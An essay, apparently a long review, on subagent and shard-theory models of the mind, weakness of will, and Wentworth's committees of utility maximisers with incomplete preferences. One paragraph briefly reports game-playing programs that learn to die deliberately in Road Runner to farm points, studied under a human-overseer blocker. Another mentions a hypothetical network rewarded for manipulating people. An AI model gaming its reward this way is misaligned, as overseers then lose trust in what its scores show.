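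He can't avoid everyone, so the promises pile up. Eventually another protector makes him exhausted and depressed. He keeps saying yes and then apologises, sincerely, for failing to deliver, until people learn not to ask him for anything important. Each protector deals with a problem the previous one caused. The default planner might have found a better solution in time, but it has no direct access to the protectors' goals and they can overrule it.

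Every step of Eric's behaviour makes some sense if a part of him expects disaster from refusing. It looks irrational to anyone who assumes that he wants free evenings and could simply refuse. Sotala thinks that most people get by with a few such towers of protectors. Problems arise when a person's surroundings change or punish nearly every mistake. One protector then triggers the next, leaving the person hardly any room to plan.

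The exhaustion is the least convincing step, because too many commitments would tire anyone, with or without a part that makes them tired. Sotala's reading would be supported only if Eric's energy returned once people stopped asking for favours, and sooner than rest alone could explain. Eric is fictional, so his case can only illustrate the model.

Sotala also describes a way to dismantle the tower. If Eric recalls the childhood memories behind the first protector and recognises that nobody will punish him for refusing now, the protector can relax. In *Resolving internal conflicts requires listening to what parts want*, Richard Ngo (2023) similarly proposes finding the fear that drives a conflict, then supplying evidence that the feared event won't happen. He compares this to exposure therapy, in which people with a phobia learn that the thing they fear is less dangerous than they believed.

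A reader of Sotala's essay doubted that all animals revise their memories in this way. A rabbit that nearly died in an open field might lose its fear gradually, after many visits without a predator. Another reader replied that researchers first discovered memory reconsolidation in rats. In this process, a recalled memory becomes open to change. Either process could free Eric from his fear, and the gradual one requires only ordinary learning.

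### From competing bids to one action

The robot's lottery of votes is a toy model; for real brains, Sotala uses one from the neuroscientist Peter Redgrave and colleagues. It describes the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Many brain systems can issue motor commands at once, but the muscles cannot carry out conflicting ones. In this model, each system sends the basal ganglia bids for or against an action. The basal ganglia give one system access to the muscles and inhibit the others.

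In Sotala's example, someone is eating at a restaurant in Jurassic Park. The hunger system's bids are winning, and the basal ganglia are inhibiting the system that responds to threats. When two velociraptors burst in through the window, the threat system becomes much more active and bids strongly for running away. The basal ganglia then begin to inhibit the hunger system, which weakens its bids and gives the threat system a further advantage. Soon the threat system controls the muscles, and the person jumps up and runs.

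This feedback can turn a narrow lead into a clear decision, so the diner doesn't get stuck between eating and getting up. Suppose the hunger system receives an input of 5 and the threat system an input of 6, and each loses activity equal to half the other's current level. They settle at about 2.7 and 4.7, so the threat system's lead grows from one to two.

Sotala applies the same mechanism to his own habit of checking his phone. When he is bored, he looks at social media and sometimes finds something interesting, which strengthens the habit. He believes he was better off when he let his mind wander, because that used to give him ideas and motivation. When he tries to resist, the urge grows until he picks up the phone.

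To replace the habit, he suggests smiling when boredom comes, attending to pleasant sensations in the body, and then letting the mind wander. At first the old habit usually wins before the person remembers the plan, so some programmes for changing behaviour spend several weeks just on noticing the habit. Once the person notices the intention to reach for the phone, slower, goal-directed systems have time to bid for the alternative. If the alternative feels better, reinforcement strengthens a new circuit that also responds to boredom, and its bids gain weight until it can win without help from the slower systems.

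A person can also bring in support from other systems. Imagining a strong and healthy body may activate systems that care about strength and health, and these then bid for going to the gym. According to Sotala, this works only to the extent that the person believes exercise will make them strong and healthy.

Minsky gives a stranger example in a passage of *The Society of Mind* that Sotala quotes at length. He was trying to work on a problem and getting sleepy. He then imagined that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it, and anger kept him awake for a while, even though Challenger had never been interested in that kind of problem. Minsky uses the word "agency" for a group of mindless agents when he is describing the job they do together. In his terms, his agency for Work had used Anger to stop Sleep.

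Minsky argues that Work can't simply switch Sleep off because a body with such a switch would soon wear itself out, just as people who could turn off hunger would starve. He concludes that evolution removed the direct connections and left only roundabout ones, such as fantasies. This would explain why people so often use tricks to control themselves, and why the tricks stop working. For example, people who promise themselves a reward for finishing a task often break the bargain or demand a bigger reward.

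But the example doesn't show that Work wanted anything. Minsky may once have happened to think of a rival while tired, and got more done. Reinforcement could then have made the thought more likely whenever he was sleepy at his desk, much as Pope and Turner think a baby learns to turn towards juice.

### Weighted bids and expected utility

Sotala argues that parts bidding against one another can approximate an expected-utility calculation, which would help explain why people behave sensibly as often as they do. A bid's strength reflects the system's estimate of how likely an action is to be the best one. The brain also gives more weight to systems with more important concerns, so immediate survival counts for more than creative exploration. Protectors get especially heavy weights because they guard against outcomes the brain treats as very bad.

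In the simplest version, each part *i* tracks one outcome and estimates the probability *p*ᵢ of that outcome if the person takes a given action. Each part also has a weight *w*ᵢ, which is negative for outcomes to avoid. The support for the action is the sum of *w*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ over all the parts. If the weights are the utilities of the outcomes, this sum is the action's expected utility, although no part has calculated it.

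Suppose a colleague asks Eric for a favour. One part of him wants a free evening, with a weight of 3, and his oldest protector wants to avoid punishment, with a weight of −10. If he refuses, he has a 90 per cent chance of a free evening, but the protector puts the chance of punishment at 40 per cent. Refusing scores 2.7 − 4, or −1.3. If he agrees, the chance of a free evening is 10 per cent and the chance of punishment is 2 per cent, so agreeing scores 0.3 − 0.2, or 0.1. Eric agrees. He would refuse if the protector's estimate of punishment after a refusal fell below 26 per cent. New evidence can therefore change his behaviour without changing what he cares about.

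The match with expected utility is looser in Sotala's own version. A system's confidence that an action is best differs from the probability of an outcome. Two systems that track the same danger would count it twice. Sotala also lets the weights vary with the situation, so Eric may rank the same outcomes differently at work and at home. Sotala supposes that evolution and culture set the weights in ways that favoured reproduction on average, so a calculation that uses them need not serve Eric's own interests.

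### Weakness of will as disagreement

Sotala describes akrasia as disagreement between subagents. In his view, someone who says "I know I should put the phone away, but I can't" does not know this as a whole person. Some subagents are convinced and others aren't, and their combined judgment favours staying on the phone.

The unconvinced systems can have decent reasons. Unhealthy food has tasted good every time, while the evidence against it comes from studies the person has only read about. Distant rewards may never arrive. Checking the phone is usually worse than daydreaming, but it occasionally turns up an article that is much better, and it is an excellent way to escape uncomfortable thoughts. When the benefits are this uncertain, the brain falls back on what has worked before.

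On this account, people change their behaviour when the mind as a whole finds it likely enough that the new behaviour is better, and no heavily weighted part, such as a protector, expects it to go badly. They also need enough slack in their lives to try it out. Stress removes that slack and pushes people back towards habits. Sotala suggests that a low mood has a similar effect, because it signals that things are going worse than expected and that this is a bad time to experiment. When a new habit is clearly better, he finds he can adopt it quickly, with only a few lapses.

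The subagent account explains Scott-Kakures's drinker, who judges that it would be better not to drink even with the bottle in hand, better than Ainslie's discounting curve does. One part can make that judgment while another part's bid wins. But Sotala treats whatever wins as the judgment of the whole mind. By that standard, Cheever's mind judged at noon every day that whiskey was best, and nobody could act against their overall judgment.

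Testing this explanation requires measuring the doubts separately from the behaviour. People who check their phones when bored could predict each time how much they would enjoy the phone and how much they would enjoy daydreaming. If both predictions become accurate and favour daydreaming, but people still reach for the phone, doubt about the benefits probably doesn't sustain the habit.

### Are the parts just smaller people?

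An old objection to theories of this kind is that they explain a mind by putting smaller minds inside it. Saying that someone drinks beer because a little person in their head likes beer explains nothing, since the little person's liking also needs an explanation. PJ Eby, who has developed his own methods for changing unwanted habits, argued in a long exchange under *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* that dividing a person into many mini-people does not reduce the mind to anything simpler.

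Sotala replied that his robot contains no mini-people. Its manager predicts when the fear model will activate, votes for something else, and learns from whether this worked. An engineer could build such a part without giving it feelings or a sense of self. The regress stops if each level is simpler than the one above, as in Minsky's account. This answers the objection for the robot, but it doesn't help a therapist who attributes a client's drinking to a frightened seven-year-old inside them, unless someone can say what simpler machinery the seven-year-old stands for.

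Eby also thought the robot had more machinery than it needed. He had once been unable to work on anything serious without stress. Reassurance and attempts at self-compassion didn't help, and becoming calmer made him feel worse. He traced this to a learned assumption that a serious goal requires stress. He calls such an assumption a model, which is passive and produces output that other parts of the brain act on. An agent pursues a goal and may have to agree before it changes, whereas a person can simply correct a model. He explained firefighters by ordinary reinforcement, because drinking brings relief now and harm later. Sotala answered that reinforcement alone would not lead us to expect someone to dread losing social standing while behaving in ways that put it at risk.

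This last reply is not decisive, because different situations can reinforce dread and drinking separately, so one person can have both. But Eby's distinction matters in practice. If Eric's fear is a passive model, good evidence should be enough to correct it. If it belongs to an agent, Eric may avoid the evidence, forget it, or think of reasons why it doesn't count.

Other critics accept that the brain has simple parts with different abilities and tendencies, but argue that calling these parts agents adds nothing to a description of what each one does. They also note that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. Defenders can reply that agency comes in degrees. For example, a university's tea appreciation society has aims and acts on them, though it is much less of an agent than any of its members.

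Sotala's robot design borrows from a system by William Saunders and colleagues (2017), who trained a program to play video games while a separate blocker learned to predict which moves a human overseer would forbid. In Road Runner, game-playing programs of this kind learn that dying at a precise moment lets them replay the first level, where points are easier to get. Thinking of the player as an agent that pursues points by any available route helps us anticipate this trick. The blocker only sorts moves into allowed and forbidden, so a list of the moves it forbids would describe it just as well as calling it an agent.

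## When a circuit counts as a subagent

In an appendix to their 2022 essay, Pope and Turner deny that shards are separate subagents, each with its own world model and mental workspace. They estimate that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. A thermostat compares a temperature reading with a setting and switches the heating on or off. It can keep a room near 20 degrees for years, but if someone leaves a window open, it goes on heating because it has no representation of windows. Pope and Turner also allow that some shards plan and reflect, which makes them much less like a thermostat.

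A reader asked whether a shard that aims to make money on the stock market and plans far ahead would be an agent. One of the essay's authors replied that even the most advanced shards probably have no world model that they can use independently of the rest of the mind. He had mainly wanted to stop readers from picturing little people in the head, and he admitted that he knew little about how advanced shards behave. On this reply, a sophisticated shard is still not a subagent as long as it relies on knowledge that other shards can also use.

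### Chan's contrast and Sotala's reply

In his list of shard theory's claims, Chan wrote that subagent models treat every part as a fairly rational agent that maximises its own utility function. A shard need not be rational, and it may be inactive nearly all the time, like a juice shard that responds to only one kind of bottle. By default it does no planning or search and only repeats tactics it learned through reinforcement. Chan added that subagent models, unlike shard theory, often include desires that evolution built in.

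Sotala replied to Chan's post that much of this was also true of the subagents in his model. Most of a person's subagents are probably inactive most of the time. They send bids to a mechanism that picks a winner based partly on past reinforcement and partly on which subagents have predicted well before. He had also distinguished goal-directed subagents from habitual ones, which mostly run strategies that earned reward in the past.

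Chan conceded the point. He had based his description on formal models from AI safety and on Wentworth's *Why Subagents?*, and he would have placed Sotala's work closer to shard theory than to those models. He still found the phrase "habitual subagent" odd, since "agent" suggests at least some pursuit of a goal. Sotala said that this was why he had switched to "subsystems" and "parts" later in his series. He had kept the series title because he had no better one, and because words such as "subagent" at least move away from the idea of a person as one rational agent.

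Sotala's reply also described how reinforcement alone could produce a part that looks like an agent. Suppose someone's anger often gets them into trouble. Reinforcement will then tend to strengthen any mental rule that blocks the anger, which could include one that makes the person feel confused whenever anger starts to rise. After enough repetitions, the person seems to have a part that wants to keep anger away and uses confusion to do it. A therapist would probably call this part a protector. But the learning process did not require a part that understood why anger was dangerous, so protective behaviour is weak evidence for an agent behind it.

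Chan's contrast about inborn desires still stood after the exchange. But it doesn't distinguish shard theory from Sotala's model in particular, because that model's protectors, such as Eric's, develop from experience.

### Five properties of a subagent

The word "subagent" covers several properties that can occur separately. *decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, an essay on possible designs for AI systems, splits agency into goals, awareness of the situation, and the abilities to plan and to act on a plan. Different systems can supply these. A patient in a coma may have wishes about treatment, while a doctor supplies the knowledge, the plan and the action. Google Maps can plan a route but has no desire to reach the destination.

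The ability to carry out a plan does little to distinguish the parts of a mind, since they all use the same muscles. A model of the other parts and the ability to make and keep agreements with them matter more, because the parts have to deal with each other. Together with a stable goal, a world model and planning, these make five properties for judging whether a circuit counts as a subagent.

A subagent in the full sense has a goal that holds across contexts. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, told Pope that he is a vegan for reasons other than taste, and that he skips the meat dishes when he reads a menu. Pope thought this was unusual. He said that in most people, choosing food activates quick shards that respond to the senses, while philosophical reflection activates a different set of shards. Filan's veganism steers him the same way in both settings, unlike a craving that appears only next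 to an open packet of biscuits.

A full subagent also has its own world model. One reader argued that shards do too, and cited a proposal by the neuroscientists Shadlen and Shohamy about how people choose between, say, an apple and a chocolate bar. They proposed that people remember how each tasted and how they felt afterwards. These memories are in physically separate networks, which have to take turns because only a few channels lead to the neurons that add up the evidence. On this view, the baby's memory that juice tastes sweet is a tiny world model that also pushes her towards juice, and it contains nothing about when to say thank you.

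If the proposal is right, shards store their knowledge separately, but this doesn't necessarily make the knowledge private. All the networks send their output to the same evidence-gathering neurons, so each network can influence any decision that activates it.

A part that searches over plans can find an action it has never tried. Someone who comes home to a jammed lock may try the back door and then phone a neighbour, whereas someone acting purely from habit would keep turning the key. A part that has a model of the other parts can predict what will activate or silence them. The manager in Sotala's robot has a very small model of this kind, which predicts when the fear model will activate.

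Making and keeping agreements is the most demanding property. Pope told AXRP in 2023 that he used to expect shards to make every trade that would benefit them, and to insure one another against bad luck. A mind whose parts did this would behave much like an expected-utility maximiser. He gave up this expectation because the deals would be too hard to work out. A shard's influence depends on context, so setting fair terms would mean forecasting which situations the person will meet and what each shard would bid in them. Even 20 features that can each be present or absent give more than a million possible situations. Pope still compares values to negotiated coalitions, so he presumably expects some deals that are easier to work out.

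The table scores the part responsible for the behaviour in each case. The protector is the manager in Sotala's robot. The last two rows are two explanations of the shopper's detour round the sweets aisle.

| Case | Goal holds across contexts | Own world model | Searches over plans | Models other parts | Keeps agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Phone habit | No, mainly when bored | No | No | No | No |
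| Protector | Wherever it predicts fear | Narrow, covering what sets off fear | No | Yes, the fear model | No |
| Sweets aisle, from habit | No, only near the aisle | No | No | No | No |
| Sweets aisle, by planning | Yes, before any sweets are in view | No, it uses the shared one | Yes, through the shared planner | Only through the shared world model | Not needed |

The thermostat scores higher than the phone habit, although Sotala would count the habit as a subagent and hardly anyone would say the same of a thermostat. The protector's score depends on who is describing it. An IFS therapist asks a protector for permission to approach an exile and expects it to keep its word, which would put a "yes" in the last column. The robot's manager can't give permission or keep a promise. A therapist and a robot designer can therefore both use the word "protector" while making quite different claims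 about the brain.

*decomposing agency capabilities without desires* also mentions a looser standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which something is an agent if supposing that it has beliefs and desires makes it easier to predict. Supposing this hardly helps with a thermostat, because we can describe its whole mechanism in one sentence. It helps more with a protector. If we know that a man's protector guards against humiliation, we can guess that he will change the subject, leave early or forget the appointment, even if we have never seen him do any of these.

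### The supermarket detour

Pope extends the argument against a single fixed ranking beyond the shopper's detour to people who hide their Oreos. He says they do this because some parts of a person try to control the situation, and thus which other parts become active. This sounds very much like one subagent outwitting another.

A simpler process might produce the detour. Pope points out that if a trainer always makes a certain sound before giving a dog a treat, the sound eventually becomes rewarding in itself. Signals of something unpleasant could similarly become unpleasant themselves. If the shopper has often had a stomach ache after buying sweets, the entrance to the aisle may become unpleasant. Turning away from it then brings relief, which strengthens the turning. A shopper who learned the detour this way doesn't need to predict their own cravings. But the stomach ache may come an hour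 after the purchase, so the brain might not connect it with the aisle.

The supermarket could find out which process is at work by moving the sweets overnight and announcing their new location at the door. A shopper who plans the detour will avoid the new location on the first visit, while a shopper with a habit will keep avoiding the old aisle and walk straight past the sweets.

Suppose the shopper does plan. At the entrance, they predict a 60 per cent chance of buying sweets if they go down the aisle and a 5 per cent chance if they go round it. A health shard's bid lowers each plan's score by 10 times the chance of buying sweets, and the extra walk lowers the detour's score by 2. The aisle scores −6 and the detour scores −2.5, so the shopper goes round.

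Suppose the shopper arrives hungry, with a sweets shard already active. This shard bids for each plan with a strength of 8 times the chance of buying sweets, so the two shards' combined bid against each plan is only 2 times that chance. The aisle scores −1.2 and the detour −2.1. The hungry shopper still leans slightly against buying sweets, but not enough to walk the extra distance.

In both calculations, the health shard responds to a predicted purchase, just as the baby's juice shard responds to predicted juice, so it never has to represent the sweets shard. The prediction comes from the shopper's world model, which includes the shopper and their record of giving in. One part of the mind can therefore appear to manage another when it is only bidding against the person's predicted behaviour.

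Whether this makes the health shard a subagent depends on where we draw its boundary. On its own, it has a goal and little else. Combined with the shared world model and the planner, it forms a system that pursues a goal, represents the shop and picks a route, which is an agent by most definitions. But this agent may last only a few minutes, because the sweets shard may have more influence over the same planner at the till, where chocolate bars are within reach.

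Two explanations of the detour don't require the mind to have parts. The first is that the shopper may have one stable ranking in which being tempted is itself unpleasant. To check this, we could give the shopper just enough cash for the items on their list. If they still take the detour, they probably dislike the temptation itself. If they now take the short way, they were worried about buying. The second explanation, Ainslie's, is that the shopper at the entrance is taking precautions against their later self in front of the sweets. The detour is evidence against a fixed ranking that ignores temptation, but it doesn't show that the mind contains several agents at the same time.

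### Pope's continuous picture

Pope already treated the boundary between parts as a matter of choice when shard theory existed only in draft documents. He imagines a small artificial network with three layers, trained by reinforcement. We would normally call the network one agent, but we could also call each layer an agent that passes messages to the next, without changing the training at all.

The choice starts to matter when the layers specialise. In Pope's example, the network earns reward for manipulating people, solving maths problems and helping people. Each layer handles only one of these tasks, and each reward changes only the layer that did the work. The layer that helps people learns nothing from the rewards for manipulation, so it never comes to value manipulation. The whole network's behaviour is a compromise between components with different values.

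In real networks, several layers contribute to each task, and rewards also strengthen connections that had little to do with earning them. Pope concludes that a trained network contains a continuous distribution of possible internal agents, each with somewhat different values, and that shards are the dense regions of that distribution. He therefore thinks looking for the one true version of a value is a mistake, like looking for a single sample that represents a whole bell curve.

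Another researcher replied that Pope's shards were basically what he had called "agenty subparts", meaning parts that we can describe well in terms of beliefs and desires. On this reading, the founders of shard theory and at least some subagent theorists are describing the same thing, and a circuit can be more or less of a subagent. But Pope doesn't explain how to measure the distance between two computations, and without such a measure nobody can tell where the distribution is dense.

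Pope's account of moral philosophy is harder to reconcile with the idea that shards are like thermostats. He imagines someone who is unsure which charity to support and considers classical utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total happiness. A utilitarian shard would help them choose a charity, but it would also apply to stealing and killing, where older shards already guide them. According to Pope, the older shards look for cases where they disagree with the utilitarian shard, then change it, restrict it to the new questions or reject it. If they literally did this, they would need to search, model another shard and reach an agreement.

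The approach that worked for the supermarket also works here. The person can use the planner their shards share to imagine stealing from a rich neighbour to pay for malaria nets. The honesty shard reacts to the imagined theft, and the person adds an exception to their utilitarianism. Although each shard only responds to thoughts, the exceptions added over many such cases look like a treaty.

This deflationary reading is my own extension of

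Pope may have had fuller negotiation in mind when he gave his example. One critic complained that shard theory starts with rules such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and negotiate, without describing the steps in between. The critic thought the theory had reproduced, inside the head, the original puzzle of how a collection of simple rules turns into an agent. Turner agreed that the gap was substantial.

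### Disagreements about words and about brains

Chan and Sotala disagreed only about words when they discussed habits. Both thought a habit responds to context, repeats what earned reward and plans very little, and they expected the same observations. It is also only a question of wording whether the health shard is a subagent by itself or only together with the planner, and how many parts a person has.

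Whether parts have private knowledge is a question about brains. Suppose the shopper, while hungry and looking for chocolate, learns that the sweets have moved to a new aisle. If all shards share one world model, the shopper should be able to use this fact to avoid the sweets after lunch the next day. If only the part that wants sweets has this knowledge, the shopper should walk into the new aisle by mistake. The answer is probably somewhere in between, since people remember bad things about their lives more easily when they are upset, and mood may also affect which shards are active.

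Whether parts do anything while they are inactive is also a factual question. One view is that a person pursues one goal at a time until a thought about what they should be working on interrupts. Another is that several systems evaluate goals in parallel. If the part that wants sweets keeps working in the background, it might lead the walker from the bakery example to decide at breakfast on a route past the shop, for reasons that seem unrelated to donuts. A shard theorist could answer that thinking about the route activated the donut circuits, so behaviour alone may not settle the question.

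Agreements are easier to test, because a real agreement should hold even when only one party is active. Someone might promise themselves ice cream on Saturday in return for avoiding sweets all week. If the part that wants sweets can keep its side of the bargain, its bids should be weaker at an airport kiosk on Thursday, even when nothing there reminds the person of their health. If the bids are just as strong, and the person resists only after remembering the promise, the memory activated other shards and there was no agreement between parts.

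Phobias are some evidence that the parts of a mind do not share all their knowledge. People can know that a spider is harmless and still be unable to touch it. The subagent explanation is that the frightened part has its own beliefs about spiders, which the person's general knowledge has not corrected. The circuit explanation is that the sight of the spider triggers the fear without involving beliefs. If the fear vanished once the person learned a single convincing fact, that would favour the subagent explanation, whereas a circuit is enough to explain gradual fading.

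## Committees that act only by unanimous consent

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth reasons from a system's choices alone, whereas the tests for subagents so far depend on what goes on inside a person. He argues that if a system never wastes resources, its choices match those of a committee in which each member maximises its own utility function and every change needs every member's consent.

### Preferences with gaps

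A system that wastes nothing can't have circular preferences, like those of the person who paid three pennies to end up with the same donut. Wentworth calls preferences without circles consistent, but they need not rank every pair of options. In his example, an agent prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni.

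Incomplete preferences are different from indifference. An indifferent agent would swap the two pizzas back and forth for free, and would also swap if paid a penny. An agent with incomplete preferences may refuse even the penny, because it doesn't rank the pizzas as equal. If it does refuse, no utility function fits its choices, because equal utilities would mean it accepts the penny and unequal utilities would mean it swaps in one direction for free.

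We could still number the pizzas in a weaker sense, so that whenever the agent has a preference, it prefers the higher number. We could number cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both 3, or swap the numbers for pepperoni and mushroom. Wentworth objects that either numbering suggests a hidden preference between the two toppings, when the agent's real preference is to keep what it has.

A committee of two describes this agent better. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushroom, so each pizza has a pair of utilities: cheese (0,0), pepperoni (1,0), mushroom (0,1), and both (1,1). The committee accepts a swap if neither number falls and at least one rises. It accepts five of the 12 possible swaps: cheese for any other pizza, and either single-topping pizza for the one with both. It rejects the reverse of these swaps because they remove toppings. The pepperoni member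 vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushroom, and the mushroom member vetoes the opposite swap. No series of accepted swaps can return the committee to a pizza it gave up, since each swap makes at least one member better off and neither worse off.

Wentworth claims that a committee of this kind can represent any consistent preferences over a finite number of options. For each pair of options the agent doesn't rank, the committee includes two members who share all the agent's preferences but rank that pair in opposite ways. Every member then approves any change the agent prefers, and one of the two vetoes any swap within the pair.

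This method usually produces more members than necessary. The smallest number that reproduces the preferences exactly is their order dimension. The pizza agent's order dimension is two, because a single member would either rank pepperoni against mushroom or swap them freely. If olives are added, and the agent accepts extra toppings but never gives one up, it needs three members. To block a swap from olives to pepperoni and mushroom together, some member must rank olives above that pair, and therefore above pepperoni alone. The same member can't also rank pepperoni above olives and mushroom together, since it would then rank pepperoni above olives, so each topping needs a different member to block its loss. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

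### Markets and hidden state

Wentworth also uses the idea that a gap means keeping what one has to handle preferences that depend on the past. He imagines preferring New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. These preferences become consistent once we split New York into two states, one for each place of departure. A traveller can't move between the two states, because nobody can change where theyrecently came from. The history is a hidden state, a variable that affects choices but isn't visible to someone who observes only the present city.

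His main example of hidden state is a financial market, where the hidden variable is how wealth is divided among the traders. Suppose one trader always keeps 80 per cent of her money in shares and the rest in bonds, and another keeps 20 per cent in shares. If the first trader has 75 of their combined 100 dollars, the market holds 65 dollars in shares. If she has 25, it holds 35 at the same prices.

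The market has no preference between these two divisions of wealth, because neither trader will hand money to the other for nothing. It accepts a trade from outside if the traders can rearrange their holdings so that none of them loses. Wentworth concludes that a market can lack a utility function and still be impossible to exploit. He says economists call this the nonexistence of a representative agent. A reader of *Why Not Subagents?* searched the economics literature with a colleague and found no general proof that markets lack a utility function. The reader thought economists mostly use the term for something else.

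### From markets to people

Selection pressures such as evolution and competition tend to remove waste, but Wentworth sees no reason why they should also remove dependence on the past. Human behaviour seems to depend heavily on the past. He therefore hypothesises that in most situations people behave approximately like a committee of utility maximisers.

The hypothesis fits inertia better than it fits weakness of will. Someone who pours away their whiskey every night and buys another bottle every noon keeps returning to where they started, but with less money. A committee that needs unanimous consent would not do this, because it would make each of the two changes only if that left no member worse off.

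One reader of *Why Subagents?* made a similar point, that unanimous agreement suits a unified mind better than one in which groups of parts fight for control. Another replied that unanimity need not be literal, since only parts strong enough to block a particular decision count, and among those it looks as if everyone must agree. But if the parts with a veto change over time, the committee can cycle through the same choices, and Wentworth's guarantee against waste no longer applies.

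Hidden state could save the committee model, but it can also make the model untestable. If a person's whole history is part of the state, no state ever recurs, so their choices can never form a cycle and some committee fits any behavior. We can test the model only if we decide in advance which differences between situations count. A single utility function has the same problem when its defenders describe outcomes finely enough.

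Wentworth also left gambles out of his argument, but he conjectured that under uncertainty each member of the committee would maximise expected utility. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* had already shown something close to this for an agent without a history. If we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty, a set of expected utilities represents the agent's preferences. If we read that set as a committee, its members may disagree about probabilities as well as about what they want.

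### A description or a mechanism

Even if a person's choices match those of a committee, their brain does not necessarily contain one. Wentworth's result is a representation theorem, which means it provides a description that fits the choices, whatever produced them.

The description is not even unique, because a committee with different preferences would approve the same five swaps. Both members could like both toppings, with one valuing pepperoni twice as much as mushroom and the other the reverse. The pizzas would then have utilities (0,0), (2,1), (1,2) and (3,3).

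We don't need a committee either. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) gives each option an upper and a lower utility, so that some options can't be compared, and applies the method to data from Ohio's 2018 elections. Suppose cheese is worth exactly 0, either topping alone is worth between 1 and 2, and both together are worth exactly 3. If the agent swaps only when the new pizza's whole range lies above the old one's, it makes the same choices as the committee.

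Two simple circuits could also produce these choices. One pushes for a swap with a strength of 1 for each topping gained, and the other pushes against it with a strength of 2 for each topping lost. The person swaps unless the push against is stronger. They accept pepperoni in place of cheese, by 1 to 0, but refuse mushroom in place of pepperoni, by 1 to 2. Neither circuit involves planning or gives pepperoni special weight. The second circuit pushes against losing whichever toppings are on the current pizza, so its effect depends on context in the way shard theory describes.

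Choices from a larger menu could distinguish the circuits from the original committee. Suppose a person with a pepperoni pizza is offered one with mushroom and olives instead. The committee's pepperoni member would veto the swap, but the circuits tie at 2 to 2, so a person with the circuits would accept. However, a different committee would make the same choices as the circuits on any menu. Its members like every topping, and each counts a different selection of toppings double, with one member for every possible selection. A swap leaves none of them worse off exactly when it adds at least twice as many toppings as it removes, which is also the circuits' rule.

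Researchers could tell the two models apart if they were able to silence one component at a time in a person's brain. If they silenced the circuit that resists losses, the person would swap pepperoni for mushroom and then mushroom for pepperoni, gaining a topping each time. If they silenced the original committee's pepperoni member, the person would swap pepperoni for mushroom but not back.

Unanimity also doesn't determine which improvement the agent will choose. Someone with a cheese pizza may swap it for pepperoni or mushroom, and both members approve of either. Circuits could settle the choice through context, for instance if the waiter's description of the mushrooms makes the person think of them. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022), a commentary on research into how descriptions affect choices, argues that this need not be irrational. The principle that equivalent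 descriptions should lead to the same choice assumes complete preferences, so it does not apply to someone whose preferences have gaps.

### A contract between the members

Wentworth changed his mind about the committee after a conversation with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who later wrote it up as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Soares argued that members who can make contracts will not go on vetoing one another. Wentworth and David Lorell developed the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* with a new pizza example, in which John and David must share a pizza and have these utilities:

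| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They could agree in advance to allow both swaps. Together they would then rank all five pizzas in the order sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

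Suppose that on half the evenings John and David start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other half they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If either can veto a swap, they keep what they have, and the average utility is 1.5 for John and 2 for David. With the contract, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and the averages rise to 2 for John and 2.5 for David.

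The contract may fail if one kind of offer is more common. If they start with mushroom on only a quarter of evenings, full cooperation lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, because he gives up anchovy so often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery held when the pair sign the contract. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of one third. They then expect anchovy on three quarters of evenings, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom on the rest. John's average rises from 1.25 to 1.5, and David's from 2.5 to 2.75.

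Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is possible whenever the agent prefers one option to another and does not rank a third against either. They call these preferences strongly incomplete, and anchovy is the third option here. If there is no such third option, the unranked options form groups that behave like ties, and numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function. The agent therefore has a reason to keep making contracts until it behaves like a single utility maximiser.

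The 2019 pepperoni and mushroom agent has no strong gap as it stands, because each topping is unranked only against the other. Wentworth and Lorell would give the two toppings equal utilities and treat the refusal to swap as a small cost of trading. The gap is strong if the agent refuses to swap pepperoni for mushroom even with a coin large enough to cover that cost, because the agent prefers mushroom with the coin to mushroom alone but ranks neither against pepperoni.

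*Why Not Subagents?* also lists weaknesses in the argument. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They must also agree on how likely each offer is, or they may not find a lottery that both accept.

Readers also objected that contracts can be expensive to make, and that traders with private information sometimes fail to reach a deal that would benefit them both. Another objection was that some choices are irreversible. Suppose each man prefers his own survival to the other's. A contract that requires John's death before a trade that would benefit him is useless, because no later trade can bring him back. Wentworth answered that if the second trade cannot happen, the committee is merely indifferent to completing its preferences. This weakens the conclusion, since such a committee loses nothing by leaving its preferences incomplete.

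The difficulty of making contracts matters most for brains. Pope stopped expecting shards to make every beneficial trade because the terms would be too hard to work out. If he is right, a person's preferences could remain incomplete even though filling the gaps would be beneficial.

### Keeping the gaps without the losses

The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that gaps cause the loss. His *There are no coherence theorems*, from February 2023, argues that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse by its own preferences than another available strategy. In his reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, he agrees that John and David's vetoes can leave them with a dominated result, but he attributes this to the veto rule.

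He proposes another rule, which he calls Caprice. The agent rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in something at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. Suppose John and David have mushroom and know they can swap it for anchovy, then the anchovy for pepperoni. Keeping mushroom is worse for both than ending with pepperoni, so Caprice excludes it. They may stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni without having to rank one above the other.

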